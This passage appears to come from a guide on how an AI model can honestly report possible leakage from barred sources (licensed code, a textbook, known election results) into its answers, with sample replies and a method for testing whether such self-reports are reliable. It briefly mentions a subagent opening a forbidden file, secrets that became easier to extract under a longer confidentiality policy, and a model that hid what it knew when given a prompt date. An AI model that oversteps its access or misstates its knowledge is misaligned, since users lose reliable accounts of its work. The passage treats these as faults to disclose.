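A model that always replies "I cannot know" may also be wrong about itself. Some models can detect injected concepts, and fine-tuned models can name the dataset a question belongs to. Stronger models may be able to detect more. A blanket statement of ignorance would then be another unsupported claim, and it would excuse a model that had not checked.

The phrase "I can't rule it out" is safer because it is compatible with partial knowledge. Better still, the model can report what it found, which gives the user something to act on. For example, it may recognise a phrase as the textbook's, remember who won the election, or notice that its code uses the same unusual constant as the barred library.

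The model should do this check after it has written a draft. Drawing its attention to the barred material beforehand can backfire, as it did when a longer confidentiality policy made secret numbers easier to recover. But when the model checks afterwards, it may remove everything it recognises, including facts it should keep, such as the year of the survey voyage. If it is unsure about an item, it should usually tell the user and let them decide.

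Researchers can test whether a model's reports of recognising material from the barred source are reliable. They can compare how often leakage occurs in answers where the model reports recognising nothing and in answers where it reports recognising something. If leakage is equally common in both, the reports are worthless. If it is much rarer when the model reports recognising nothing, users can rely on the reports to that extent, and the model can express more confidence.

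### Replies for code, a forecast and a textbook

For the programmer who wants a library without licensed code, the model could reply:

> I didn't open the old library, and the session log lists every file that I or my subagents read. I probably learned from its code in training, so I can't rule out that it shaped this design. I recommend running a similarity check against the old releases before you change the licence.

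The opening claim is acceptable only if the model has checked the full log. If a subagent did open a barred file, the reply has to change:

> A subagent opened one of the old source files while looking up a setting. I've stopped work. The code written since then is in the last two commits, and you may want to discard it.

OpenAI's rules require a model that has acted against its instructions to stop at once and tell a person. Waiting until the end of the task would leave more code to discard. If the programmer needs evidence that the new code is independent, the model should recommend a clean room with human programmers rather than another session of the same model.

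A past-dated forecast calls for a stronger warning, because the user will probably treat the number as a measurement. If the model knows the result, it could say:

> I know who won this election. Judging only by polls from before your cutoff, I'd say 60%, but I can't tell how much the result affected that number. You could test my forecasting with questions whose answers aren't known yet.

If it does not remember the result, it should not claim to be ignorant of it:

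> I don't recall the result, but the election took place before my training data ended, so I may have learned it. I wouldn't use this forecast to measure forecasting skill.

The model should answer the question about what it knows before it adopts the earlier date, because a date set in the prompt can keep a model from admitting what it knows, as it did with GPT-5. If the user only wants a story set before the election, none of this is necessary.

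For the teacher, one sentence is usually enough:

> I didn't open the textbook for this, but I may have learned some of it from there in training.

The model should put this sentence outside the explanation itself, so that the teacher can hand the explanation to students without naming the book. It should add something only if it has found something:

> I gave the ridge's spreading rate as a rough range because I associate the exact figure with that textbook. You may want to compare my order of topics with the book's.

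The word "associate" is deliberate, because "I learned this figure from the textbook" would claim too much.

If the teacher needs an explanation that the textbook cannot have influenced, the model should say that it can't guarantee one. A colleague who has never studied from that textbook could write the explanation, though they may have learned from someone who had. An explanation published before the textbook would be safer, unless the textbook's author had already circulated a draft.
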